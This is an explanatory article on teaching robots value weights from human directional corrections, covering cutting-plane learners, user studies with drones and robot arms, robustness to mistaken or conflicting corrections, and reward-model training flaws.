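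The researchers adapted the ellipsoid method of Amin and colleagues to this problem. An expert evaluated the learner's driving in each new context and gave a demonstration only if it wasn't close enough to the best. The alternatives were two descent methods, which repeatedly adjust the weights to make the demonstrated behavior score better relative to the learner's own.

In theory, the ellipsoid method is much better at reaching high accuracy. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with log(1/ε), while the general guarantee for the descent methods grows with 1/ε². Under that guarantee, ten times the accuracy could take up to a hundred times as many demonstrations. In the simulation, however, both descent methods improved faster and needed fewer demonstrations than the ellipsoid method. All the methods eventually matched the expert's driving.

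The comparison favored the descent methods because they reused all the earlier demonstrations until their weights stopped changing, while the ellipsoid method used each demonstration for only one cut. Belogolovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees don't cover this reuse. Comparing descent with a cutting-plane method that kept all its inequalities would have been fairer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the enclosing ellipsoid, which can't shrink faster than its fixed rate even when the demonstrations are very informative, than against cutting planes in general.

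The researchers did not use the ellipsoid method in their next experiments, on sepsis treatment, because it needs an expert to check every decision. In a simulator based on hospital records, a descent method learned treatment policies nearly as good as the expert's, even though they often chose different actions. Similarly, the arm in the cup example did fairly well even though one weight was far from its true value.

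Xie and colleagues also found a smaller difference than the theory might suggest. On the simulated pendulum, they replaced the center of the largest inscribed ellipsoid with a random point from the hypothesis set, and such a point can be near the set's edge. Over 50 runs, the learner needed an average of 11.9 corrections with random points and 11.8 with the center, though the number varied more between runs with random points.

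## What happened when people corrected robots this way

In the simulations so far, a program that knew the true weights supplied the corrections, so every push was valid. A person has to judge the direction by eye while the robot moves. Two studies tested how well people manage this with a cutting-plane learner. Both measured whether the robot ended up doing its task, because the participants' true weights were unknown.

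### Two keyboard games

Jin and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers, aged 20 to 37, from Purdue University's College of Engineering. Sixteen were men, and five of the 17 had no background in robotics. Each person played two simulated games. In one, a robot arm with two joints had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a drone had to fly through a gate and land on a target. The learner had no information about the obstacle or the gate, so it depended on the player to steer the arm around the obstacle and the drone through the gate.

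Players corrected the robot as they watched it move, using the arrow keys for the arm and six keys that raised, lowered or tilted the drone. Everyone played five rounds of each game with the direction-only method and five with a magnitude-based method, which treated a longer key press as a larger correction. The researchers varied the order of the methods between players and did not tell them which one was running. A round counted as a failure if the robot hadn't succeeded after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the drone game.

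| Game | Method | Rounds won | Corrections per won round | Early rounds lost before steady success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm (5 weights) | Direction only | 97.65% | 3.66 | 0 |
| Arm (5 weights) | Magnitude | 80% | 11.21 | 0.82 |
| Drone (7 weights) | Direction only | 94% | 3.27 | 0 |
| Drone (7 weights) | Magnitude | 82% | 12.20 | 0.24 |

The difference in the number of corrections is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The averages may understate it, because they leave out failed rounds, in which players used up all their corrections. If we count each failed round in the arm game as 20 corrections, the averages become about 4 and 13.

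The difference in success rates is less certain. Out of 85 rounds with each method, players won 83 with direction-only corrections and 68 with magnitude-based ones in the arm game, and 80 and 70 in the drone game, with p-values of about 0.03. A few people accounted for most of the magnitude-based failures in the arm game. Some of the magnitude-based failures in the drone game may have been due to the limit of 15 corrections, since an average win with that method took 12.2.

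In a survey afterward, 10 of the 17 players said that the robot seemed much "smarter" with the direction-only method.

Jin and colleagues also asked one person to teach a real drone to fly through a gate. The person was new to the research but had practiced on the simulated drone. The first flight passed to the right of the gate, and the person corrected it sideways. The second was too low, so the person pressed the key for "up". On the third, the drone flew too close to the gate's left pillar, and the person pressed a key to steer it away before an automatic stop halted it. The learner used that correction, and the fourth flight succeeded. One run isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that a person can sometimes correct a fault before an emergency stop makes correction impossible.

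### Was it the signal or the algorithm?

The two methods in the games used different learning algorithms as well as different signals. The direction-only learner removed part of its hypothesis set and moved its estimate to the center of what remained. In one round of the arm game, the first key press moved a weight from 0 to −1.5, a quarter of its range. The magnitude-based learner instead changed each weight by a preset multiple of how much the correction changed the corresponding feature.

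Jin and colleagues argue that players needed more corrections with the magnitude-based learner because they chose bad magnitudes, but the learner may also have been slow to learn from good ones. A third condition, in which the same learner treated every key press as the same size, would have helped to separate these explanations. Holding down a key is also an unusual way to express magnitude, and people might choose better magnitudes by pushing a physical arm.

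The pendulum simulation of Xie and colleagues has a similar problem. In it, a rival learner needed about 240 corrections, compared with 12 for the cutting-plane learner. The rival used a standard optimizer called Adam with a step size of 0.02, which usually limits the change in each weight to about 0.02 per update. The cutting-plane learner's first guess for one weight was −2, and the true value was 1. If the rival started from the same guess and made one update per correction, it would have needed about 150 corrections to reach the true value, however informative they were. Its best run took more than 160. Much of the twentyfold difference may therefore come from the step size.

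Learning from the magnitude of corrections can work well with real pushes. *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) describes an experiment in which 12 people at Rice University corrected a three-jointed robot by pushing it. The learning method was based on the assumption that people push harder when the robot is further from the right path. The researchers compared this method with two others, one in which the robot returned to its original plan after each push and one in which it changed only the next part of its path.

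When the robot had the wrong path, the learner followed the right one more closely than either alternative did and needed less of the person's time. Participants rated their confidence that it had learned at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 and 2.0 for the alternatives. Results were mixed when the path was right but the timing was wrong, and one participant said that "changing the speed of the robot was difficult". The study did not test a direction-only learner, but it shows that people can give useful magnitudes when they can feel how hard they are pushing.

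### Teaching a safety limit with 20 weights

Xie and colleagues tested people on larger problems, with 20 weights describing which behavior was unsafe. The participants were 15 Arizona State University students, 13 of them men. In one game, a drone had to fly through a narrow gate and reach its targets six times in a row. In the other, a robot arm had to reach targets through a slot without its gripper hitting the slot. Each person made ten attempts at each game. An attempt failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the player gave up.

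Players succeeded in 89.3% of attempts at both games. Successful attempts took an average of 15.7 corrections with the drone and 16.5 with the arm. The learner's starting guess kept the drone away from the gate, so players spent the first few corrections getting it to approach. The number of corrections varied much more in the drone game. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because its longer flights gave people more choice about when and where to intervene.

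The same people then taught a real robot arm to pour water from a watering pot into a sink while moving past the sink. They corrected the arm by moving it by hand, and the learner used the direction the arm's hand had moved. The pot's nozzle stayed sealed during the lesson. Once the person was satisfied, the researchers unsealed the nozzle and weighed the water the arm poured. An attempt succeeded if the arm poured more than 50 grams.

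People succeeded in 84% of these attempts, with an average of 6.88 corrections. Xie and colleagues suggest the task took fewer corrections than the games because it allowed more ways to succeed and people could see the robot better in person. They attribute the slightly lower success rate partly to inexperienced participants being cautious around a real robot and partly to noise and delays in the recorded corrections.

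In these tests, people could teach a robot a limit with 20 weights in a few minutes of key presses or pushes, although wrong corrections caused most of the failures. None of the tests with people included another learning method, so they don't show that direction-only corrections work better than the alternatives.

### Fewer corrections than weights

In all four simulated games, people succeeded with fewer corrections on average than there were weights to learn. To compare this with the theory, the table shows how much of the hypothesis set would remain after the average number of corrections, both under the published limit, which allows each correction to leave 1 − 1/d of the volume, and under exact halving. The last column converts the volume under exact halving into the range left for each weight, assuming all the ranges shrink equally.

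| Game | Weights | Average corrections | Volume left, published limit | Volume left, exact halving | Range left per weight, exact halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, arm | 5 | 3.66 | 44% | 8% | 60% |
| Jin and colleagues, drone | 7 | 3.27 | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Xie and colleagues, drone | 20 | 15.7 | 45% | 0.002% | 58% |
| Xie and colleagues, arm | 20 | 16.5 | 43% | 0.001% | 56% |

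These figures are approximate. The safety method adds a second half-space with each correction, which can remove more of the set. Jin and colleagues' learner averages all the key presses from one run into a single cut, so it may have made fewer cuts than assumed in the table.

The robots succeeded long before the learner could have identified the weights. With a tolerance of 0.1, shrinking the set of possible weights to the target volume would have taken 16 exact halvings in Jin and colleagues' arm game and 28 in their drone game. In their pendulum simulation too, the robot's motion matched the ideal after about 10 corrections, but the learner needed about 20 to identify the weights.

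One round of the drone game helps explain this. For each of the three directions in space, the value model had one weight for the drone's coordinate and another for its square. Together, these six weights defined the point where the position penalty was lowest, which attracted the drone. The seventh weight penalized thrust. The player therefore only had to move the attracting point until the drone's route bent through the gate.

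The player did this with five key presses, which made four cuts. By then, the attracting point was about 3 meters along the first axis, −5 meters along the second and 2 meters above the ground. Three of the seven weights still had their starting values to two decimal places. The last cut moved another weight from −2.45 to 4.89, almost half its range, so the learner's guess was still changing a lot just before the player won.

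Jin and colleagues report that different players used different corrections to win, so the acceptable set was apparently large enough to reach in several ways. But each round ended when the robot succeeded, and the researchers did not test the learned weights on a new task. If someone had moved the gate, the drone would still have flown its old route, because its value model contained nothing about the gate.

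### The drone that learned only the top of the gate

Xie and colleagues' drone game shows what can happen to weights that a task never tests. All three targets were higher than the gate, so the drone was always climbing as it approached. It tended to fly too high, and people mostly corrected it near the gate's top edge.

When the researchers averaged the learned weights and drew the resulting safety limit, it matched the top edge but not the bottom one. They expect a drone with these weights to fail if it has to reach a target below the gate.

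Corrections at the top taught the learner so little about the bottom because of how the features are defined. Each feature measures how close the drone is to a particular line in the plane of the gate. Ten lines are at different heights, and ten are at different positions from side to side. A feature's value falls to about 0.6% of its peak five meters from its line. A correction near the top edge therefore constrains the weights for nearby heights but hardly affects those for heights far below.

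More corrections wouldn't have solved this while the targets stayed in the same places, because the players had no reason to correct a fault they never saw. The success test couldn't reveal the problem either, because it used the same three targets. Xie and colleagues recommend adding lower targets so that people also have to correct the drone near the bottom edge.

### Using advice to change actions directly

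Other methods use directional corrections to adjust the robot's policy, the rule that chooses an action in each situation, without learning value weights. The best known is Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans). When a person indicates a direction, COACH moves the robot's action a small preset distance that way and trains the policy to produce the new action.

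This creates a problem when the learner reuses old advice. Suppose a gripper moves at 5 cm per second and should move at 10. A person says "faster", and COACH sets a target of 6. Once the gripper reaches 9, training on the old target again would pull it back toward 6, so COACH often has to discard all but the most recent advice.

*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using each correction to rule out part of the space of actions. The simplest version of its method, CLIC, keeps every action closer to the corrected action than to the original one. In the gripper example, this means every speed above 5.5. A speed of 9 satisfies the condition, so the old advice does no harm. The learner can store all its corrections and narrow the set of acceptable actions over time, much as a cutting-plane learner narrows the set of weights.

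Li and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, such as lifting an object with two arms, with a program giving the corrections. With direction-only corrections, CLIC succeeded 93.3% of the time on average, compared with 39.3% for a neural network version of COACH and 1.5% for diffusion policy, a widely used imitation method. Diffusion policy succeeded 96% of the time when the program demonstrated exactly the right actions. It failed with direction-only corrections because it copied each slightly improved action as if it were ideal.

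The version of CLIC in this test kept only a cone of actions around the person's direction, a stronger assumption than that the correction pointed into the right half of the action space. In one task, success fell when the cone was wider than 120 degrees, because it then contained too many bad actions. A 120-degree cone requires the person to point within 60 degrees of the best direction, so the method got more information from each correction but tolerated less error in its direction.

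CLIC also needed far more experience than the cutting-plane learners. It took about 43,000 time steps on average to approach its final success rate, and the program could correct it at every second step. The cutting-plane learners needed fewer than 20 corrections because their designers had already supplied the features and a model of how the robot moves.

In two of Li and colleagues' three tasks on a real robot, a human teacher gave CLIC directional corrections. One task was catching a ball, which happens too quickly for a person to demonstrate easily with ordinary controls. After training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always within two. The other task was pouring marbles from a bottle into a bowl. The teacher began by showing the robot exact actions, then switched to directional corrections after about 16 rounds because they made small adjustments easier.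 This supports Jin and colleagues' argument that magnitudes get harder to provide as the robot improves, although the evidence is from a demonstration, not a study with recruited participants.

*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) extends CLIC to policies that choose a short sequence of actions at once. Each correction again rules out a region of possible actions.

### Who took part and what they had to teach

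The two cutting-plane studies tested 32 people, 29 of them men, all recruited at universities. Samples like these are enough to show that some people can use a method after a practice round or two. Because the same people tried both methods in Jin and colleagues' games, that sample was also large enough to detect a threefold difference in the number of corrections. But we can't infer from these samples how often older people, or people who have trouble using a keyboard, would push in the wrong direction.

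Larger datasets exist, but they measure different things. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses 3,585 physical corrections from an earlier study with 120 people from a university community. Participants first intervened at many different stages of the robot's motion. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it was following preset paths, so the data can't show whether a robot that learned from these corrections would have improved in the way people wanted.

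The games also made it easy to see what the robot should do. Anyone can tell whether a drone has hit a gate, and the players didn't have to express a personal preference about how it should fly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) studied less obvious preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, which participants expressed by typing corrections in ordinary language. But the researchers chose the preferences in advance and showed participants the ideal path beside the robot's current one. The study therefore tested whether people could communicate a preference they had been given, which may be easier than working out their own.

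That study also illustrates how much learning depends on the features. Its system, FLEX, can change which features it uses. FLEX learned the intended preferences from people's corrections and expert demonstrations. The competing methods got worse over time as they accumulated irrelevant features.

In the cutting-plane studies, the designers fixed the features before anyone gave a correction. Xie and colleagues knew roughly how far away the gate was and placed all their features at that distance. Jin and colleagues used general-purpose formulas, which they recommend when designers don't know which features matter, but these worked because moving one attracting point was enough to guide the drone through the gate. Li and colleagues doubt that weighted sums of features can handle more complex robot tasks. The small numbers of corrections needed in these games therefore apply to tasks that designers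 have already reduced to a few suitable weights.

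## Mistaken corrections, disagreeing overseers and values outside the set

The guarantees so far assume that every correction is valid. A false correction, one that points the wrong way under θ*, makes the learner discard the side of the boundary that contains θ*. Later cuts only shrink the set, so the learner can't recover θ*.

Even a low error rate makes losing θ* likely over many corrections. Jin and colleagues calculated that their simulated pendulum would need at most 55 corrections. If an overseer errs 5% of the time, independently for each correction, the probability that θ* survives 55 cuts is 0.95⁵⁵, or about 6%. A learner that needs only 25 cuts, the limit for the center-of-gravity method, still loses θ* 72% of the time.

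One remedy is to have the overseer correct the same plan several times and follow the majority:

| Corrections per cut | Chance that a cut is wrong | Chance that θ* survives 55 cuts | Total corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 55 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 67% | 165 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 94% | 275 |
| 7 | 0.02% | 99% | 385 |

A false correction can do more damage the earlier it comes. Suppose a single weight lies between 0 and 10 and its true value is 8. The learner guesses the midpoint, 5, and the overseer says "lower" by mistake. The learner now considers only values from 0 to 5. Even if the overseer says "higher" every time after that, the guesses approach 5 but never pass it. If the same mistake comes after six correct answers, the remaining interval is only about 0.16 wide, and the learner ends up within 0.08 of the true value.

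Xie and colleagues saw this happen with people. In one failed attempt at the drone game, the player mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and could not get the drone back on course. Players still succeeded in almost 90% of attempts at that game. If they had erred 5% of the time, only 44% of runs of 16 corrections would have been free of mistakes, so they either erred less often or made many mistakes that did little harm.

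### Errors that repeat

The majority vote works only if the errors are independent. Suppose the overseer watches the robot from an angle that makes one plan in twenty look too low when it is really too high. The error rate is again 5%, but the overseer will make the same mistake all five times. The majority is then wrong as often as a single correction, and θ* remains in the set after 55 cuts only 6% of the time, even though the overseer has given 275 corrections.

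Different viewpoints or overseers would help more than repetition in this case. But if everyone shares the same misunderstanding, such as confusing two keys, adding people doesn't help either.

### Averaging and slack

The methods of Jin and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues allow for some mistakes, because they only require the average of several corrections to point the right way. If every key press has the same size and acts along the same line, averaging is equivalent to a majority vote. But with physical pushes, one hard push in the wrong direction can outweigh two gentle ones in the right direction. The learner would have to scale each push to the same length before averaging to keep magnitude from affecting the result.

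Xie and colleagues also suggest adding slack to the inequality, so that the learner discards only those weights under which a correction would have made things worse by more than some amount ε. This moves the boundary behind the guess and keeps a strip of weights that an exact cut would have removed. (They leave this extension for future work, along with a statistical filter that would reject suspicious corrections before they cut anything.)

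With one weight, suppose the slack puts each boundary 1 unit behind the guess. An interval of width w then shrinks to w/2 + 1, so its width approaches 2 but never falls below it. The slack also protects only against small errors, where the true value is within 1 unit of the guess. In the earlier example, the false "lower" at a guess of 5 would leave the values from 0 to 6, which excludes the true value, θ* = 8. More slack would keep θ* in the interval but would also stop the learning sooner.

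### Replacing the set with probabilities

The learner can avoid permanent mistakes by never ruling out a possible value completely. It assigns a probability to each one and lowers the probability of those that conflict with an answer.

*Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) describes the version for a single unknown number. The learner always guesses the median, so each side holds half of the probability. If answers are correct with probability p, the learner multiplies the probabilities on the indicated side by 2p and those on the other side by 2(1 − p). With p = 0.95, these factors are 1.9 and 0.1. One false answer therefore cuts the true value's probability to a tenth, and it takes about four correct answers to restore it.

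This takes far fewer answers than voting. An answer with a 5% error rate carries about 0.71 bits, compared with one bit for an answer that is always right, so in the long run the learner needs about 1.4 times as many answers as it would without errors, while voting needs five times as many.

However, the learner has to know roughly how reliable the overseer is. If it assumes 95% but the overseer is right less than about 78% of the time, the wrong answers outweigh the correct ones, and the learner tends to assign less probability to values near the true one. Underestimating reliability is safer. A learner that assumes 70% when the overseer is right 95% of the time still gains about 0.42 bits per answer.

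With several weights, each answer under this rule makes the probabilities change abruptly at its boundary. Many such changes produce a distribution with separate peaks, for which only Grunbaum's weaker guarantee of 1/(d + 1) holds.

A smoother model of the overseer fixes this. Let z be the rate at which a push would change the cost under weights θ, so that z is negative when the push is an improvement. In a logistic model, the probability that the overseer pushes this way and not the opposite way is

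1 ÷ (1 + e^(kz)),

where k says how sharply the overseer can tell good directions from bad ones. The learner multiplies the probability of each θ by this number.

The resulting distribution is log-concave, which means that its logarithm never curves upward along any straight line. The bell curve is log-concave, and so is a uniform distribution over a convex set, such as the learner's initial box. The logarithm of the logistic formula, −ln(1 + e^(kz)), curves downward as z changes. In a weighted-sum model, z is ⟨h, θ⟩ + b, which changes at a constant rate along any line through the space of weights, so the logarithm never curves upward along such a line. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, and a sum of functions that never curve upward never curves upward either. The distribution therefore stays log-concave after any number of corrections, including false and contradictory ones.

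Grunbaum's bound then still holds in its general form. Any flat cut through the mean of a log-concave distribution leaves at least 1/e of the probability, about 36.8%, on each side. This is because such a distribution is the limit of projections of convex sets with more dimensions, where the probability at each point is the amount of the set that lies above it. A cut through the mean of the projection corresponds to a cut through the set's center of gravity, and Grunbaum's minimum is at least 1/e in any number of dimensions. The higher minimums for small d no longer apply, since even with one weight, a distribution that decays exponentially has only 36.8% of its probability above the mean.

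When corrections can be mistaken, a correction rules nothing out, so the bound guarantees only that neither side of the boundary starts out nearly certain. How much the learner gains from a correction depends on how reliable the overseer is, and in the logistic model the overseer becomes less reliable as the learner's guess improves. In units where the overseer is right 73% of the time when the guess is off by 1, the overseer is right only 52.5% of the time when the guess is off by 0.1. Halving the error eventually takes about four times as many corrections in total, so the number of corrections no longer grows with just the logarithm of the accuracy.

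The logistic model also handles gross mistakes badly. If someone presses the wrong key when the robot is far from the ideal, the model gives that correction a probability near zero, which sharply lowers the probability of θ*. Adding a small fixed chance of pressing the wrong key would limit this drop, but the distribution might no longer be log-concave.

### Guarantees against false answers

A learner that doesn't know which answers are false can still guarantee finding the right one if it knows a limit on the number of false answers. Stanislaw Ulam posed a simple version of this problem in the 1970s, asking how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between 1 and n if some of the answers may be lies. When n is large, each lie allowed adds about log₂ log₂ n questions. For a million numbers, that is about four extra questions per lie, on top of the usual 20.

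A learner that knows the limit on false answers can wait for more evidence before it removes anything. If at most one answer is false, for example, θ* can conflict with at most one answer, so the learner can safely discard any weights that conflict with two. With several weights, however, the remaining set may not be convex. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020) gives an algorithm that stores the half-spaces until they imply a single flat cut that is certain to keep θ* and removes enough volume.

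*Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* (Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider, 2022) uses probabilities instead, and the learner doesn't need to know the limit. In contextual search, the learner knows the boundary's angle before it guesses. The paper's first method for this problem multiplies the probabilities on the indicated side by 3/2 and those on the other side by 1/2, leaving a narrow strip around the boundary unchanged.

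The proof tracks the total probability in a small ball around θ*. A false answer at most halves it. A true answer to a guess that was off by more than ε raises it by 50%, because the ball then lies entirely on the correct side of the strip. Since a probability can't exceed 1, each false answer allows at most 1.7 bad guesses beyond the round in which it occurs. With C false answers, the total number of bad guesses is on the order of C + d × log(1/ε), which is the best possible. The earlier method's limit multiplied C by log T × log(1/ε), where T is the number of rounds.

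However, the computation can grow with Tᵈ because every answer divides the space into more regions. Paes Leme and colleagues' second method therefore uses an update that keeps the distribution log-concave. It raises or lowers each point's probability in proportion to the point's distance from the boundary, and the learner guesses the mean. The total error is on the order of C₁ + d × log T, where C₁ measures how far the false answers were from the truth, not how many there were. An answer that is only slightly wrong therefore adds little to the total error.

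This second guarantee also applies to direction-only corrections. The mean doesn't depend on the direction, so the learner can guess the mean before the overseer chooses which way to push, and the boundary still runs through the guess. The error in each round is the distance from θ* to that boundary. The guarantee again doesn't cover how good the robot's plans are if the overseer picks directions that barely matter.

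### Training a learner to expect mistakes

*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues) starts from a learner that keeps a single guess and adjusts it after each push. This learner keeps no set of candidate values, so it cannot rule out θ*, but a push that is too hard can move its guess past θ*, and the guess may then oscillate.

The system adds a correction term to the learning rule. Before the robot interacts with anyone, a neural network is trained on simulated people whose preferences come from a list of likely ones and whose pushes contain random errors. The training rewards adjustments that bring the robot's guess closer to the simulated person's true weights. As a result, the robot can learn the same thing from a wider range of imprecise pushes.

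In simulations with a robot arm, this approach led to less regret than four alternatives, even when the random error and a consistent bias were both larger than in training. In a driving simulation with errors that large, it did no better than most of the alternatives. When the simulated preferences didn't follow the expected pattern, it lost its advantage in both settings.

Mehta and colleagues also had 12 people correct a real arm in three tasks. On average, people spent less time correcting the robot than with two earlier methods, and regret was lower at the end. The list of likely preferences covered two of the three tasks, so the designers had already given the robot much of what it needed to learn. Mehta and colleagues limit the size of the correction term because a larger one could stop people from teaching preferences that aren't on the list.

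### True weights outside the box

All of these methods assume that some hypothesis in the set represents what the overseer wants. If none does, the set is misspecified, and the learner can become confident in a wrong hypothesis.

Central cuts never leave the set empty, so an empty set can't serve as a warning that something is wrong. Each boundary runs through a guess inside the set, so some weights remain on either side. If the learner updates after every correction, the set keeps shrinking but always contains another guess, whether or not the corrections make sense.

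Xie and colleagues found a different warning sign for one kind of misspecification, in which acceptable weights exist but lie entirely outside the initial box. They prove that the hypothesis set then collapses onto the edge of the box. Each correction keeps the acceptable weights on the correct side of its boundary, even though they are outside the box. If an interior point of the box also survived every cut, so would everything on the straight lines between that point and the acceptable weights. Those lines fill a region with positive volume, part of it inside the box, but the cuts shrink the remaining volume to zero, so no interior point can survive them all.

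In practice, after the maximum number of corrections, the learner checks whether its guess is very close to the edge. In a simulated pendulum, the researchers deliberately capped both weights at 0.8, although the true weights were 0.6 and 1. The guesses moved steadily toward the edge, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

This kind of misspecification is easy to fix by enlarging the box. The learner can keep its earlier corrections because they remain valid, and when there are few weights, doubling every range requires only a few more corrections.

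The drift can also reveal a false correction. In the example with one weight, the guesses piled up against 5 after the mistaken "lower". Because 5 is in the middle of the original range, a test that looks only at the edge of the box would miss this. A learner could check whether its guesses are piling up against the boundary set by an old correction and, if so, ask the overseer about that correction again. Sometimes the correction would turn out to be right, with θ* close to the boundary.

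### Missing features

The proof doesn't cover a missing feature, because it requires that some weights, inside or outside the box, agree with every correction. If the overseer wants the cup to stay upright and the value model doesn't include tilt, there may be no such weights. One correction for tilt may imply a higher closeness weight and the next a lower one, so the set can collapse in the middle of the box without warning. Xie and colleagues suggest starting with a few features and adding more until the user is satisfied, which leaves it to people to notice the problem.

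*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that checks whether any of its hypotheses explains what the person did. For corrections, the robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, the rest of the push was probably meant to affect something the robot doesn't model.

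Suppose the robot models only distance from the table, and a person pushes its arm with 3 units of force downward and 4 sideways. A downward push of 3 units alone would have had the same effect on that distance. The squared efforts are 25 and 9, a difference of 16. If the person had pushed only 0.5 units sideways, the difference would have been 0.25. The robot's confidence is inversely proportional to this difference, so it is 64 times lower for the first push.

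The robot then changes its weights less when it is less confident that it can explain the push. In one example, a person repeatedly corrected the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's model included only distance from the table. A standard learner changed the weight on that distance and began to oscillate. The learner with the confidence estimate mostly left its weights alone. It still didn't learn to keep the cup upright, but it could stop and ask for clarification instead of learning something false.

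This test uses the size of the push, but much of the evidence is in its angle, so a version for direction-only corrections seems possible. It would work less well with arrow keys, which limit the angles at which people can push.

The robot can also mistake clumsiness for a missing feature. Mehta and colleagues point out that a robot that ignores unexplained pushes may learn nothing from a very imprecise person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the opposite error, in which the robot treats a missing feature as slight noise. This error becomes more likely as the value model gets richer, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single correction. The robot then needs many varied corrections to detect that no single hypothesis explains them all.

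### Overseers who disagree

Two overseers can both be right about their own values and still give contradictory corrections. If they push the same plan in opposite directions, the two half-spaces share only their boundary, and the hypothesis set is effectively empty. If the learner averages the pushes first, they cancel out and the learner gets no information from them.

If the overseers take turns, the result depends on who goes first. Suppose the first overseer thinks a weight should be 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the second thinks it should be 2. The learner starts by guessing 5. If the first overseer answers first, he says "higher", and the learner keeps the upper half and guesses 7.5. The second overseer then says "lower". As they keep alternating, the guesses converge on 6.67. If the second overseer answers first, they converge on 3.33. In both cases the interval halves with every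 answer, as expected from the theory, but the learner becomes certain of a value that neither overseer holds.

A learner can compromise by choosing the weights that best fit everyone's answers overall. Developers usually train reward models this way, so that the models learn from people's comparisons how to score a chatbot's responses. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, examine how the trained model can rank response B above response A even if every judge prefers A. The judges can also be principles, such as helpfulness and avoiding toxicity, so the model can give the higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

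They show how this can happen with a single judge if there is a limit on the overall size of the weights. Here is a version with numbers, where higher scores are better. The judge's weights on two features are 0.5 and 1, and there are three responses:

| Response | Features | Judge's score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

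The judge prefers C to B. But A differs from the other two by about 1 on the first feature, while B and C differ by only 0.01 on each feature. Separating A from the others improves the fit far more than separating B from C, so training puts almost all the available weight on the first feature, which ranks C below B. With several judges, disagreement has the same effect as a limit on the weights, because large weights make the outvoted judges' answers extremely unlikely under the model.

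A cutting-plane learner wouldn't make this mistake, because it would treat the preference for C as a half-space and discard any weights that violate it. The problem comes back if the learner softens its cuts to cope with disagreement, since it may then violate a small unanimous preference to fit larger differences better.

More flexible models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded parameters. In an idealized setting where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the two options always differ by the same amount, linear models do respect unanimous preferences, but they can still violate majority preferences. The choice of comparisons therefore matters even when everyone answers correctly.

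Sometimes no linear model can match the judges' preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear model can rank them only in ascending or descending order, so it can't put the middle one first even if everyone prefers it. Majority preferences can also be inconsistent, with one majority preferring A to B, another B to C and a third C to A.

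Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate adjustment to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as their method can keep. A large total means the features can't represent what people want. New responses have no adjustment, though, so only the linear score is useful for them. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes preference violations by the linear score alone. On a dataset of real people's preferences, it produced 16% fewer violations than standard training.

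### Overseers who change their minds

A single person can disagree with their earlier self. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change with age, hunger, stress and the passage of time. People often plan to wait for a larger reward, then choose a smaller immediate one. They also have several kinds of preferences at once, such as a wish for comfort now and a long-term commitment that conflicts with it.

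A hypothesis set can't follow such changes because it only shrinks. If the overseer's preferred weight moves from 2 to 8 after the learner has ruled out everything above 5, the new corrections look like a long run of errors. A learner that uses probabilities can recover, but it needs roughly as many new corrections as it had supporting the old value. Discounting older corrections speeds up recovery, but it also keeps the learner from ever becoming very certain about values that stay the same.

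Asking a question can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran describe findings that people judge the same medical treatment differently when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate. They also describe findings that choosing an option can make people value it more, especially if their initial preference was weak. So when someone answers the same question the same way five times, the first answer may have created a preference that the other four only repeated.

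## Why the guarantees fail for neural network value models

A designer who worries that a fixed list of features leaves some out could replace it with a neural network, which learns its own features from raw measurements. The network passes these measurements through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The symbol θ now stands for the parameters, which can number in the hundreds of thousands.

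The guarantee that each correction removes a fixed share of the hypothesis set depends on three conditions: the set is convex, every cut is flat, and the learner can compute a center. Weighted sums of features meet all three. Jin and colleagues derive the flat cut for cost functions that can depend on the robot's commands in any smooth way but must be linear in the weights θ. Xie and colleagues allow neural network features in their safety method, as long as the corrections change only the weights on those features. The conditions fail when the corrections also have to determine the parameters inside the network.

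### Two parameters are enough

The smallest example has one measurement, x, and two parameters:

value = w₁ × w₂ × x.

Suppose a network has a single unit between its input x and its output, and two parameters, w₁ and w₂, that can each lie anywhere between −4 and 4. The input x is how many centimeters outward a robot arm swings, with negative numbers meaning inward. If higher values are better and a preset penalty of x²/2 discourages large swings, the best swing is w₁ × w₂ centimeters.

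The learner guesses 1 for both parameters, so the arm swings out 1 cm. The overseer pushes it farther out. Under the true parameters, this push changes the value at a rate of w₁w₂ − 1, so the correction implies that w₁w₂ is at least 1. The parameters could both be positive or both be negative, so the correction leaves two separate regions in opposite corners of the square, which together cover 38% of its area.

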